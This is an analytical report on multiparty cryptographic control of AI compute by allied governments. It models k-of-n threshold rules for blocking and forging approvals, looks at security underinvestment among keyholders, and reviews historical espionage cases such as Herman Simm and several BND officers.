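# Weakest-link security when allied governments hold keys to AI compute

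## What would it mean for allied governments to hold keys to AI compute?

AI compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Since 2024, several researchers have proposed that its largest uses should need approval from more than one party, and some want those parties to be governments. This report considers a version in which a country with a great deal of AI compute, most likely the United States, shares control of it with its allies. Each ally holds a cryptographic key, and the chips run the largest jobs only if enough allies use their keys to approve them. This report calls the country whose compute the keys control the host state, and any government that holds a key a keyholder.

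The aim is to prevent any single government, or any faction inside one, from using that compute alone. But allies differ in how well they resist spies, hackers and pressure, and anyone who controls an ally's key controls that ally's approval. The damage the least secure ally could do depends on what its key allows, and the proposals differ on this even though they use similar terms.

### Compute and training runs

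An AI model learns from data during training, the most compute-intensive part of its development (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A training run is one complete round of this process, in which thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs its tasks well. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

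Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and notes that the most capable systems take months to train.

People who want to govern AI focus on compute because it is physical. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but Sastry and colleagues argue that a regulator can count chips and deny people access to them, and that chips come from a very concentrated supply chain. Belfield locates that chain in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. This concentration makes it conceivable to build a lock into every advanced chip at the factory, and it gives certain allies the leverage to ask for a key.

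### Signatures, keys and licences

A digital signature is a number attached to a message that shows which key was used to sign it. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a mathematically linked public key, which anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, and anyone with the message, the signature and the public key can check it. The check fails if someone has altered the message, and in practice nobody without the private key can compute a signature that passes. A chip that carries the public keys of several governments could therefore check their approvals by itself.

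The check shows that somebody signed the message with the private key, but not who signed it or whether the keyholder government understood and wanted the result. The chip therefore cannot distinguish a genuine approval from a forged one, meaning one that passes the check even though the government did not knowingly and freely give it.

A keyholder may own a whole key or only a share of a common one. The best-known way to divide a secret is Shamir's Secret Sharing. In its simplest form the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one point on the line. Any two points fix the line and so reveal the secret, while a single point is compatible with every possible height. If six holders out of nine must cooperate, the line becomes a curve that takes six points to fix:

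f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the secret, and whoever sets up the scheme picks the other coefficients at random. When the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, five points leave every value of s equally likely. Separate signatures and shares can both implement a k-of-n rule, under which an action needs valid approval from at least k of n keyholders. Unanimity is the case where k equals n.

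The last piece is the licence, a signed, time-limited permission without which a governed chip stops or slows down. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) defines "offline licensing" in the usual way, as a scheme in which chips hold time-limited licences and need periodic renewals from a governing authority to operate. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes licences that also contain a budget of computation. The chip can enforce both the budget and the expiry date without network contact, so the authority can stop the chip by declining to renew its licence.

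### The proposals

Sastry and colleagues gave an early statement of the idea. They imagine a "start switch" for very large training runs, controlled by several parties who cast digital votes and vetoes. Manufacturers would modify AI chips to begin processing only after all the parties had cryptographically signed the workload. The possible parties they name are government regulators, independent auditors or an international body. They have a domestic setting in mind and do not include allied governments as such. They call the scheme speculative and think that perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it.

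Their precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on a nuclear weapon that, in their description, requires several authorised people to open it. The comparison holds only in part, because people who unlock a warhead ordinarily answer to one government that can vet and replace them, and no government can vet another's officials in that way. Sastry and colleagues also see a political difficulty, since the mechanism makes it harder for anyone to act alone but gives great power to every party with a veto. They note that generous veto rights have blocked desirable projects in other fields.

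Belfield, a co-author of that paper, includes multiparty control in a proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belfield compares it to "distributing a veto" and intends it to discourage smuggling, since a diverted chip is useless without the approvals. Belfield's paper on the agreement also separately proposes a US-led partnership with allies to train the largest models.

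Work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, explicitly treats governments as keyholders. A flexHEG is a small extra processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that checks what an AI chip does against a set of rules. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) described rules that the parties would set and update together by cryptographic means. In *Part III* of a later series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) worked out a mechanism in which major states or groups of states act as "approvers". The manufacturer puts the approvers' public keys into the processor during assembly, and the device accepts a rule change only if all approvers have signed it. A rule might forbid training above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. Once such a rule is in force, a training run that satisfies it needs no further signature.

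Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because major states would probably insist on a veto. Under a k-of-n vote, other states could combine against one of them, for instance by throttling the type of chip that it mainly uses. The drawback of unanimity is that the approver most tolerant of risk sets the risk tolerance of the whole system. Their analysis is largely about rival blocs, so an alliance that borrowed the design would be using it for a somewhat different problem, with less hostility among the keyholders and perhaps less suspicion too.

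The most concrete allied version is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note that the philosopher William MacAskill published in January 2026 and describes as work in progress. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill proposes that nine founding states develop it jointly: the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States.

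Two technical devices would restrain the host. The project would encrypt the model weights and distribute parts to each founder, "if technically feasible", so that decrypting them would take at least six of the nine founders. The data centres would also have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could access. MacAskill wants these devices because voting rules restrain only members that respect the results. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could carry most decisions alone, while major decisions would need a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. His stated worry is that the United States might defect, for example by taking full control of the data centres after AGI exists.

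### Starting, stopping and unlocking

A key can let its holder start a run, stop one, or unlock a finished model. The proposals combine these powers in different ways.

| Power | Proposal | Whose agreement it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run | Sastry and colleagues | All parties sign the workload |
| Change the rules for starting runs | Aarne and Petrie | All approvers sign the new rules |
| Stop chips by withholding a licence | Aarne and Petrie | All licensing states refuse, since one signature keeps a chip running |
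| Stop chips with a kill switch | Forethought | Unspecified; the leadership of every founder has access |
| Unlock model weights | Forethought | Two-thirds of the founders |

A start power works before any harm occurs, and under unanimity a single missing signature is enough to keep the chips idle. A stop power works during the run. It can be exercised by command, as with a kill switch, or by silence, as when nobody renews a licence. These two forms can give power to very different parties. In the operating licence that Aarne and Petrie describe, a signature from any one of a set of major states is enough, so an ally that falls silent, for whatever reason, can't stop the run on its own.

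MacAskill does not say how many of the nine founding governments would have to act together to use a kill switch. If one could use it alone, any of the nine could halt the project, and so could anyone who gained control of one of them. If all nine had to act together, the United States could block the switch by refusing to join in, so the switch would not guard against a US defection, which it is meant to prevent. Its purpose therefore seems to require a threshold below nine.

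MacAskill concedes in a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the United States might not accept the kill switches. He offers a milder variant, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy its own at any time if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A hostile intelligence service that captured one founder's switch could then destroy only that founder's chips.

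Unlocking happens after training and is hard to undo. Once six founders have combined their shares to decrypt a model, a copy of the decrypted model would survive even if they later changed their minds. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips need them in usable form to run the model. A host that seized the data centres while the model was running might therefore obtain the weights, unless the hardware also protected them during use. An unlock key would not prevent the host from training a second model on the same machines. The allies would need a start or stop power as well to prevent that.

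### How far the technology has come

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no prototype of multiparty cryptographic control of training runs. The paper rated 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and multiparty control received the lowest rating, which is reserved for concepts without a clear path to implementation. Ansari wrote that a builder would have to work out how to manage the keys, what the chips should do when a signatory fails to respond, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay the approvals would add. The ratings are based on published literature, so they would miss any secret government work.

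The components are further along. Digital signatures and secret sharing are ordinary cryptography. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has keys fused in at manufacture and starts only with signed firmware. For licensing by a single authority, Ansari considers a version built on such commercial features to be near-term, but one that could resist a nation-state with physical access to the chips still needs research and development. One design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across each chip, each requiring a valid licence. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would add less than 1% to the area of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls of this general kind might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough.

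*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include approval by an authority before training, four include kill switches and three include offline licensing, but the comparison has no category for training runs that several governments must sign together. *Resourced Authority* (August 2026) lists a regulator, an escrow agent and a threshold group of stakeholder representatives as possible holders of the licence-signing key, and treats the choice as a basic assumption about trust. No prototype appears to have been made public since Ansari's survey, so any assessment of how allied keyholders would perform has to rely on paper designs and governments' record of guarding other secrets.

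### What the keys are for, and how they could fail

The case for spreading keys abroad rests on a fear of concentrated power. MacAskill wants no single country to control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because that country could become a world dictatorship. A coalition of democracies seems safer to him than one democracy, since each member fears domination by the others and will demand checks. The same reasoning applies to a faction within the host state. A president, an agency or a group of officers might gain control of every key the host state holds and still lack the foreign ones.

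All this assumes that a foreign government decides how its key is used. *Resourced Authority* describes whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority. By the same logic, a thief who obtains the key gains that authority.

- **Blocked legitimate training.** An adversary that has penetrated, hacked or coerced a keyholder causes it to withhold an approval or to trigger a stop, and a run that the rules allow does not take place.
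- **Forged approval.** The adversary uses the keyholder's key to approve an illegitimate run, one that the agreed rules forbid, such as a run in the service of a seizure of power. The adversary need not be a foreign enemy. It may be the host state itself, or a faction within it, since these are the parties that the keys exist to restrain.

Requiring more signatures makes forgery harder but obstruction easier, so a design that protects well against one may be vulnerable to the other.

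Compromise could also leak secrets. Sastry and colleagues point out that parties voting on a training run must know its relevant features to judge it, and that some of these may be sensitive. They suggest strict limits on what the parties receive, and further research on proofs that would confirm a claim about a run without revealing the details behind it.

MacAskill acknowledges part of the problem when he lists "More actors, which could make infosecurity harder" among the drawbacks of an international project compared with one run by the United States alone. He expects the opposite in comparison with private development, because more government involvement could improve security. The remark is a single line in a table, and elsewhere the note links information security to the theft of model weights, without discussing stolen or misused keys. Its membership criteria also leave open how well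 each country could guard a key. The Five Eyes countries qualify partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four founders qualify because of their place in the semiconductor supply chain, which gives them bargaining power but is no evidence that they could keep a key secure.

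## When is a group of keyholders only as secure as its weakest member?

A group of keyholders is only as secure as its weakest member when one member's failure is enough to cause the harm. Whether it is enough depends on the approval rule and on what the adversary wants. If all nine allies must sign before a run starts, an adversary who controls one of them can stop the run but would need all nine keys to forge an approval. If any one ally's signature is enough, the adversary can forge an approval with the weakest key but could stop the run only by preventing all nine from signing.

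### Counting the members an adversary needs

Under a k-of-n rule, forging an approval takes k compromised keyholders. Blocking a run takes a blocking group of n − k + 1, because that leaves only k − 1 keyholders who can still sign. The two numbers add up to n + 1, so raising the threshold by one means that forging takes one more keyholder and blocking takes one fewer. Under a six-of-nine rule, forging takes six compromised keyholders and blocking takes four. If all nine must sign, forging takes nine and blocking takes one.

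In *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) describe the same trade-off for a single key that several parties hold in shares. As in Shamir's scheme, k − 1 shares reveal nothing, and the group can lose at most n − k members and still sign. Requiring every share therefore gives the most secrecy but the least availability. They warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security.

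They say "at best" because some schemes are more fragile than the count suggests. Their example is RSA, a common signature system. Signing a message m with RSA means computing m^d modulo N, where d is the private key and N is a public number. A dealer can split d into three numbers that add up to it. Each holder raises m to the power of its own number, and multiplying the three results gives the ordinary signature without anyone reassembling d. But if any holder returns a wrong result, the signature is invalid. If the chip checks the finished signature, it rejects the invalid one and the group is delayed.

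The dealer, who splits the key into shares, is a further weakness because they have seen the whole key and could sign alone. An alliance can avoid this by generating the shares jointly, so that nobody ever holds the whole key, or by giving each government a separate key and having the chip count signatures.

### How a chip would count signatures

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, of the flexHEG series, give pseudocode for such a count. They wrote it for updates to the firmware, the built-in software of the small processor that enforces the rules. A chip could check the approval of a single training run in the same way if the keyholders signed a description of the run. The function receives the update, a set of signatures labelled with the signers' names, a list of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number k. It then works as follows:

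1. It computes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. It starts an empty list of valid signers.
3. It goes through the signatures and skips any whose named signer is unauthorised or already on the list.
4. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key, and adds the signer to the list if the signature passes.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the list contains k names. If it runs out of signatures first, it rejects the update.

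The function skips duplicates, so a thief with one key can't sign six times. It also ignores an invalid signature without rejecting the whole update, and a bad signature in an ally's name doesn't stop the ally's real one from counting later. An adversary therefore can't spoil an approval by sending invalid signatures, as a dishonest holder could in the simple RSA scheme. To block the update, the adversary has to keep enough genuine signatures from arriving.

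Every authorised signature counts the same, however well or badly the ally guards its key. Governments also have no way to vote "no". A government that objects can only withhold its signature, which has the same effect as losing its key or an adversary blocking its messages.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could require different numbers of signatures. Changes to the whole system might require a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a parameter within a set range. An update could also change the list of signers or the value of k, so the group's protection against forgery is only as strong as the lowest threshold that allows such a change. An adversary who forged one of these updates could set k to one and never need the other keys again. If the group instead required unanimity, an ally under an adversary's control could block its own removal, because removing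 a keyholder would require that keyholder's signature.

### An illustrative group of nine

Suppose that p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities that an adversary compromises each keyholder within a year. Suppose also that the compromises are independent of each other, and that an adversary who compromises a keyholder can both use its key and withhold it. Under unanimity:

probability of blocking = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

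probability of forging = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If any one member can approve alone, the two formulas swap. For thresholds in between, the probability is the sum of the probabilities of every combination in which the adversary controls enough members.

In this invented example, nine allied governments hold keys. Five have a 2% chance of being compromised each year, three have a 10% chance and one has a 30% chance. If all nine must approve an action, compromising any one of them is enough to block it. The chance that none is compromised is 0.98⁵ × 0.9³ × 0.7, or about 46%, so the chance of blocking is about 54%. Forging approval requires compromising all nine, and the chance of that is 0.02⁵ × 0.1³ × 0.3, or about 1 in 10¹².

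For six-of-nine it helps to set the weakest state aside and look at the other eight first. The chance that the adversary compromises at least three of them is about 0.46%, and the chance of at least four is about 0.022%. Blocking takes four members in all, so the adversary needs three of the eight if it has the weakest state and four if it does not:

0.3 × 0.46% + 0.7 × 0.022% ≈ 0.15%

The same method gives the chance of forging. If the adversary has the weakest state, it needs five of the other eight, and the chance of getting them is about 6.1 in a million. If it does not have the weakest state, it needs six, and the chance is about 0.1 in a million. Weighting these by the chance of each case gives about 1.9 in a million overall.

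If the weakest state is certain to fail, 0.3 becomes 1 and 0.7 becomes 0. The table shows the results for several thresholds.

| Rule | Blocking, weakest at 30% | Blocking, weakest at 100% | Forging, weakest at 30% | Forging, weakest at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of nine | 1 in 10¹² | 3 in 10¹² | 54% | 100% |
| Five of nine | 0.007% | 0.02% | 0.007% | 0.02% |
| Six of nine | 0.15% | 0.46% | 2 in a million | 6 in a million |
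| Seven of nine | 1.9% | 5.4% | 3 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million |
| All nine | 54% | 100% | 1 in 10¹² | 3 in 10¹² |

If the weakest state is certain to be lost, the risks of blocking and forging both roughly triple under a six-of-nine rule but remain small. Under a unanimity rule, the same loss makes blocking certain but hardly matters for forging.

Under a unanimity rule, the group is even less secure against blocking than its weakest member. The group has a 54% chance of being blocked, compared with the weakest state's 30% chance of being compromised, because any of the other eight states can fail as well. If the weakest state became perfectly secure, the chance of blocking would still be 34%. Improving that state's security is still the best place to start. Halving its probability of compromise lowers the group's chance of blocking by about 10 percentage points, while doing the same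 for one of the 2% states lowers it by about half a point.

The top row applies to Aarne and Petrie's operating licence, which any one of the licensing states can renew. If eight of the nine states in the example decided to stop a run, a key stolen from the ninth would be enough to renew the licence. Requiring only one state's key makes it hard to shut down a country's chips unfairly, but it also makes a fair shutdown easy to defeat.

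If the allies expelled the weak state and the other eight kept a threshold of six, the chance of forging would fall from 1.9 to 0.1 in a million, but the chance of blocking would rise from 0.15% to 0.46%. Blocking would become more likely because the weak state, despite its 30% chance of compromise, has a 70% chance of being able to sign when another ally can't.

The two risks are equal at five-of-nine, where forging and blocking both take five members, but equal percentages in the table do not mean equal harm. Agrawala (2021), in a thesis on threshold cryptography, argues that the threshold can be at most half the group if the group must keep working when the number of malicious members is close to the threshold. MacAskill's six-of-nine rule for unlocking model weights is above that limit, so it gives up some availability for protection against misuse. That may well be the right choice,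 because unlocking is so hard to undo.

### What the simple calculation leaves out

An alliance can have several well-guarded members and still be easy to block, because an adversary chooses its targets. To block a run under six-of-nine, the adversary can attack the weakest state and the three 10% states and ignore the five best-guarded ones. To forge an approval, it has to break into at least two of those five.

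The example also uses one probability for both an adversary's ability to sign with a government's key and its ability to stop that government from signing. A thief who copies a key can sign with it, but the government can still sign with the original. An adversary who cuts a government's communications can stop it from signing but can't sign for it. Brandão and colleagues make a similar point about shared keys: an attacker may break secrecy by passively picking up leaks, but may need to actively intrude to corrupt the output. A serious estimate would need at least two probabilities for each ally, and the allies might rank differently on each.

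Time matters even more for forging, because a copied key stays useful until someone replaces it. The table covers only one year. If the same keys stayed in service for five years, with the same risk each year and no government noticing its loss, the chance of compromise over that period would be about 10% for the strongest states, 41% for the middle three and 83% for the weakest. The chance that an adversary had collected six keys would then be about 0.65%, more than 3,000 times the one-year figure. Brandão and colleagues describe schemes that regularly issue new shares of the same secret, so that old stolen shares no longer count towards the threshold. This works only if the honest holders erase their old shares.

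### When one flaw exposes several keyholders

The very small numbers in the table come from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the compromises are independent. A common flaw, such as a weakness in a shared supplier or device, breaks that independence because it exposes several keyholders at once.

Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that gives an adversary all nine keys. The probability of forgery is then at least 1% under every rule, which is about 5,000 times the earlier figure for six-of-nine and about ten billion times the earlier figure for unanimity. Unanimity now gives almost no more protection against forgery than six-of-nine, but it raises the chance that an adversary can block a run from about 1.2% to 54%.

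The threshold regains its value if the flaw affects only part of the group. Suppose the five strongest states store their keys in the same model of device, with a 1% yearly chance of a flaw that exposes only those five. Under six-of-nine, the adversary then needs just one more key, and the chance of forging is about 0.5%. Under unanimity, it needs all four remaining keys, and the chance is about 3 in a million. A government with weaker security but different equipment can therefore protect the group against a shared flaw, while another strong government with the same equipment can't.

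Under a six-of-nine rule, separate break-ins would be the larger forging risk only if a flaw that exposes every member had less than about a 2 in a million chance of occurring each year. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a real system meets that standard, so estimates of an alliance's security should probably start with what its members share.

Brandão and colleagues list several levels at which parts of a system can differ, including the operating system, vendor, processor architecture, location, access control and the authority that certifies identities. Allies could differ on most of these. Other parts are harder to vary:

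- **The signature algorithm.** If every keyholder uses the same one, a mathematical break exposes them all. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that resist quantum computers for this reason.
- **The standard.** Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately put subtle weaknesses into two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think that collaborators who do not trust each other, and who must justify every design choice, could make such a backdoor much harder to hide.
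- **The chip.** All the signatures pass through the same check. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack on this kind of check in which someone changes the voltage at the exact moment when the device verifies a signature. On an unprotected device the check can then pass wrongly, and the attacker needs no keys at all. Common defences include repeating the important steps and comparing the results.

Using different components recreates the trade-off between preventing forgery and preventing blocking. Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting guarantee processors from several manufacturers, giving them the same instructions and comparing their outputs. They add that this may let one compromised processor sabotage the chip. Aarne and Petrie describe a version for rival blocs in which the device might lock down whenever the processors disagree. Requiring unanimity among processors, like requiring it among governments,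 protects against forgery but leaves the system vulnerable to blocking.

### Why a weak keyholder may underinvest

So far the probabilities have been fixed, but governments decide how much to spend on security. What one government spends may depend on what the others do.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied this kind of problem in a 1983 article on public goods, benefits that everyone in a group enjoys no matter who pays for them. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) applied the analysis to the reliability of computer systems. Reliability depends on the lowest effort in the group in the weakest-link case, the highest effort in the best-shot case, and the sum of all efforts in the total-effort case.

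When a run needs every keyholder's approval, preventing an adversary from blocking it is close to a weakest-link good, because every member has to resist the adversary. One honest and uncompromised member is enough to stop a forged approval, so preventing forgery is close to a best-shot good.

In Varian's model, member i chooses an effort xᵢ that costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability that it works is P, which rises with the effort that counts, at a slowing rate. Member i's expected payoff is

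vᵢ × P − cᵢ × xᵢ

In the weakest-link case, no member gains by making more effort than the least active member, because the extra effort doesn't make the system more reliable. Each member also has a level of effort beyond which more isn't worthwhile, even if everyone else matches it. The lowest of these limits is the highest level the group can sustain without outside incentives, so the member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the reliability of the whole system.

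An ally might have a low ratio of benefit to cost because it gains little from a training run in another country, particularly if it has no large AI developers of its own. Its costs might also be high, for example if it has to build a secure facility and a vetting system that a larger ally already has. Neither reason requires bad faith. Varian finds that if all members have the same costs and benefits, the group chooses the socially best level of effort even in the weakest-link case, so underinvestment comes from differences between members. When costs differ, adding members tends to make a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a member with very high costs.

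#### When it pays to secure an ally's key

A second invented example shows when the others should pay. Two allies must both sign, and the system's probability of failure is e^(−x), where x is the lower of their efforts. A member that considers only its own interests stops adding effort when the probability of failure falls to c/v, where c is its cost per unit of effort and v is its loss if the system fails. The strong ally has v = 100 and c = 2, so it wants to lower the probability to 2%. The weak ally has v = 10 and c = 3, so it stops at 30%, and the strong ally has no reason to do more.

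Now suppose the strong ally pays for all further effort on both sides. One more unit from each ally costs it 5 in total, so it continues until the probability of failure is 5%. This takes about 1.8 more units from each ally and costs about 9. The strong ally's expected loss from failure drops from 30 to 5, so it is about 16 better off after the extra spending. The weak ally also gains and pays nothing extra.

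In this model, and starting from the weak ally's preferred level, paying is worthwhile for the strong ally if

v(strong) / v(weak) > 1 + c(strong) / c(weak)

If costs are equal, the strong ally has to value the system more than twice as much as the weak one does. A host state that wants to run the largest training jobs could easily meet this condition. The difficulty is more likely to be practical, because one government can buy another a vault or a signing device more easily than it can pay for stricter vetting of the other's officials and confirm that the vetting took place.

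#### Free riding on other keyholders

Varian finds that for a best-shot good, only the member with the highest benefit-cost ratio makes an effort, and the rest rely on that member. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) reaches a related conclusion: adding redundancy to systems that depend on people can lower reliability because each person counts on the others.

This casts further doubt on the figure of 1 in 10¹² for forging under unanimity. If eight of the nine allies relaxed their security until each had a 50% chance of compromise, and the last stayed at 2%, the chance of forging would be about 8 in 100,000. That is still low, but it is about 80 million times the original figure. The risk of blocking might keep the allies from relaxing that far, since some precautions protect against both blocking and forging.

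A six-of-nine threshold protects the group from its weakest member, but it also removes most of that member's reason to improve its security. In the nine-state example, the weakest state's security affects whether an adversary can block a run only when exactly three of the other eight states are compromised, which happens about 0.4% of the time. Under unanimity, it matters whenever none of the others is compromised, which is about 66% of the time.

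A six-of-nine threshold also makes each member a less attractive target than unanimity does. Varian considers an attacker who gains w if the system fails and whose effort costs d per unit. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit, c/v, is lower than the attacker's, d/w, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the defender's ratio is higher, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attack continues. Under unanimity one captured key can stop a run, so w is large, and a small ally with little at stake may permanently face continued attacks that demand its maximum effort. Under six-of-nine the same key is worth much less to an adversary that does not expect to capture the three more it needs to stop a run.

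#### Standards and liability

Varian's remedy for the weakest-link case is a negligence rule. The group sets a required standard of care, and a member that falls short must pay for the damage if the system fails. Making members pay for a failure regardless of how careful they were does not generally produce the right level of effort in this case. For keyholders, the standard might cover how a government stores its key and which officials may use it. A court could not easily impose damages on a sovereign state, so the other allies would need another penalty, such as suspending the negligent government's key.

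The allies would also need to know whose security had failed. Brandão and colleagues note that a signature made from shares of one key looks like any other signature and does not reveal which holders took part. The allies therefore could not tell from a forged approval whose shares the adversary had used. If they instead signed with separate keys, the approval would show which keys had been used.

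Allies that pay to secure a weak member also have to be careful about what they give it. If the host state sends the same signing device to all eight of its partners, it may improve the weakest partner's security but introduce a flaw shared across the group. The host would also be supplying the devices meant to restrain it.

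## How far have spies penetrated allied governments?

The nine-state example used a made-up probability that each ally was compromised. Past spy cases can't provide the real probabilities, because the public only learns about spies who were caught. The cases are better evidence of which posts hostile services' agents have held, how long they went undetected and who found them.

How much harm a spy could do to a keyholder would depend on the spy's job. A spy who looks after the signing device might copy or use the key, which would let an adversary forge an approval. An adviser to the minister might persuade the government not to sign. Most officials with a security clearance could do neither, but they might find out who holds the device, where it is and how the government reaches its decisions. No government appears to have held a key to AI compute yet, so any claim about what a past spy could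 have reached is inferred from that spy's job.

### Herman Simm and NATO's secrets

Herman Simm headed the security department of the Estonian defence ministry, which coordinated the protection of state secrets, granted access to them and handled classified material from NATO and the European Union. Between 2001 and 2006 he also travelled abroad to negotiate agreements on protecting classified information.

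He spied for Russia for 12 years, according to *Estonia, NATO Weigh Damage Done By Russian Mole* (Lobjakas, 2009). He lost his post in 2006, but the Warsaw Institute, a Polish think tank, reports that he stayed on as an adviser to the ministry and kept copying documents for Russia. The Estonian authorities arrested him in September 2008, and the following February a court convicted him and sentenced him to 12 and a half years in prison. He had passed on more than 3,000 secret Estonian documents as well as NATO material, according to RFE/RL (2019).

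NATO and the European Union sent several teams of investigators to Tallinn under the supervision of a US officer, according to Fox News' *Russian Spy in NATO May Have Passed U.S. Missile Shield Secrets*. NATO then wrote a classified 141-page damage report. The report concluded that Simm was the most damaging spy in the alliance's history, according to Spiegel's *NATO Report Concludes Estonian Spy "Most Damaging in Alliance History"* (2010).

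Simm's post resembled the one a government might create for the person in charge of its key. An official like him could clear the people who handle the signing device and write the rules for storing it. Requiring two officials to sign together would offer limited protection if he could also clear a second agent. Russia would also have learned something from his work on security agreements about how other countries protect shared material, so a spy in one keyholder's security office could make better-guarded keyholders easier to attack. The simple calculation for nine allies left this out because it treated each compromise as independent.

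Estonia had help from Western services in finding Simm. He met his Russian handlers several times a year in other EU countries, and Russian diplomats in Estonia had no part in the operation. The Warsaw Institute says that one of the handlers led Western services to him, and the Estonian security police then gathered evidence with allies. The Security Police Board later cited the case as an example of the agency's "high professional level". That is a reasonable description of the investigation, but by the time Simm was caught, he had been spying for most of the period since Estonia regained independence.

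### Spies inside the German intelligence service

Germany is one of MacAskill's nine proposed founders. On 21 December 2022, police arrested Carsten L., an officer in the country's foreign intelligence service, the BND. *Indictment Filed on Counts of Suspected Treason* (2023), from the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, sets out the allegations against him and a businessman, Arthur E.

Prosecutors say that the two men met a Russia-based entrepreneur in September 2022 and agreed to obtain BND data for the FSB, Russia's domestic intelligence service. Carsten L. then printed or photographed nine internal documents about a technical intelligence project, and Arthur E. took the material to Moscow. An FSB officer gave Arthur E. a list of questions, and Carsten L. looked up the answers in BND data. The FSB allegedly paid Carsten L. at least €450,000 and Arthur E. at least €400,000.

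Their trial opened in December 2023 and was still running in October 2026, according to *BND-Affären*, a survey of past BND scandals by the German news agency dpa. An unnamed NATO official told VICE that Carsten L. was a supervisor in signals intelligence, and that he was first noticed when an allied service intercepted Russian intelligence that had clearly come from the BND. DW reported that Bruno Kahl, the BND's president at the time, called the leak "very manageable" and of little use to Russia, though he had an obvious interest in playing it down.

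If the allegations are true, the FSB could send specific questions to an agent inside the BND and get answers within weeks. An adversary seeking a forged approval would need an agent that responsive, because it would have to get a particular message signed at a particular time. Nothing in the indictment suggests that Carsten L. could have gotten such a message signed. A signals intelligence supervisor might know a good deal about how his government protects a key without being able to use it.

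The dpa survey also covers Markus R., a BND employee who sold the CIA more than 200 documents between 2008 and 2014 for at least €80,000. The United States, the likely host state, therefore had an agent inside an allied intelligence service for six years. In 2015 it emerged that the BND had also spied on allies, using its own search terms against targets in EU and NATO states, including governments. An ally that guarded its key only against Russia and China would therefore be ignoring other allies with a motive to steal it.

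On 6 October 2026 German police arrested August Hanning, who ran the BND from 1998 to 2005, and Manfred D., his former chief of staff. Prosecutors suspect Manfred D. of selling Hanning about 2,000 documents, many containing classified information, according to Arab News' *Ex-German spy chief arrested for espionage, treason*. They allege that Hanning once used such intelligence to write an analysis for a foreign intelligence officer, but have not established whether the officer received it. The officer's service was not Russian, according to German media cited in ČT24's *Německá policie zadržela bývalého šéfa rozvědky BND pro podezření ze špionáže*. Neither man has been tried, but Hanning went into pre-trial detention on 7 October, as n-tv's *Ex-BND-Präsident Hanning kommt in U-Haft* (2026) reported.

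Manfred D. was chief of staff to Hanning's successors from 2012 until 2026. B.T.'s *Tidligere tysk efterretningschef anholdt i spionagesag* (2026) reports that prosecutors date the supply of information from 2010 to June 2022. ČT24 adds that the suspicion arose from a police search of Hanning's home in September 2025 in an unrelated case. If prosecutors are right, documents left the BND for 12 years, and for about the last ten they came from the office of its head. A chief of staff might handle the papers for a decision to sign even if somebody else held the device.

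### Older cases in Britain, North America and West Germany

Some of the deepest penetrations on record happened in large, experienced services. The Cambridge spies were five British men, recruited by Soviet intelligence in the 1930s, who rose in the Foreign Office and the intelligence services. One of them, Kim Philby, headed the section of MI6 that worked against Soviet intelligence and later represented MI6 in Washington. A spy in such a position could warn an adversary that the allies suspected a key had been stolen, giving the adversary time to use the key before the allies replaced it.

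In the United States, Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both worked in counterintelligence while spying for Moscow. Neither man's job gave him control of a government's signature, but each knew about investigations that might have exposed other agents. They too could have protected a spy with access to a key.

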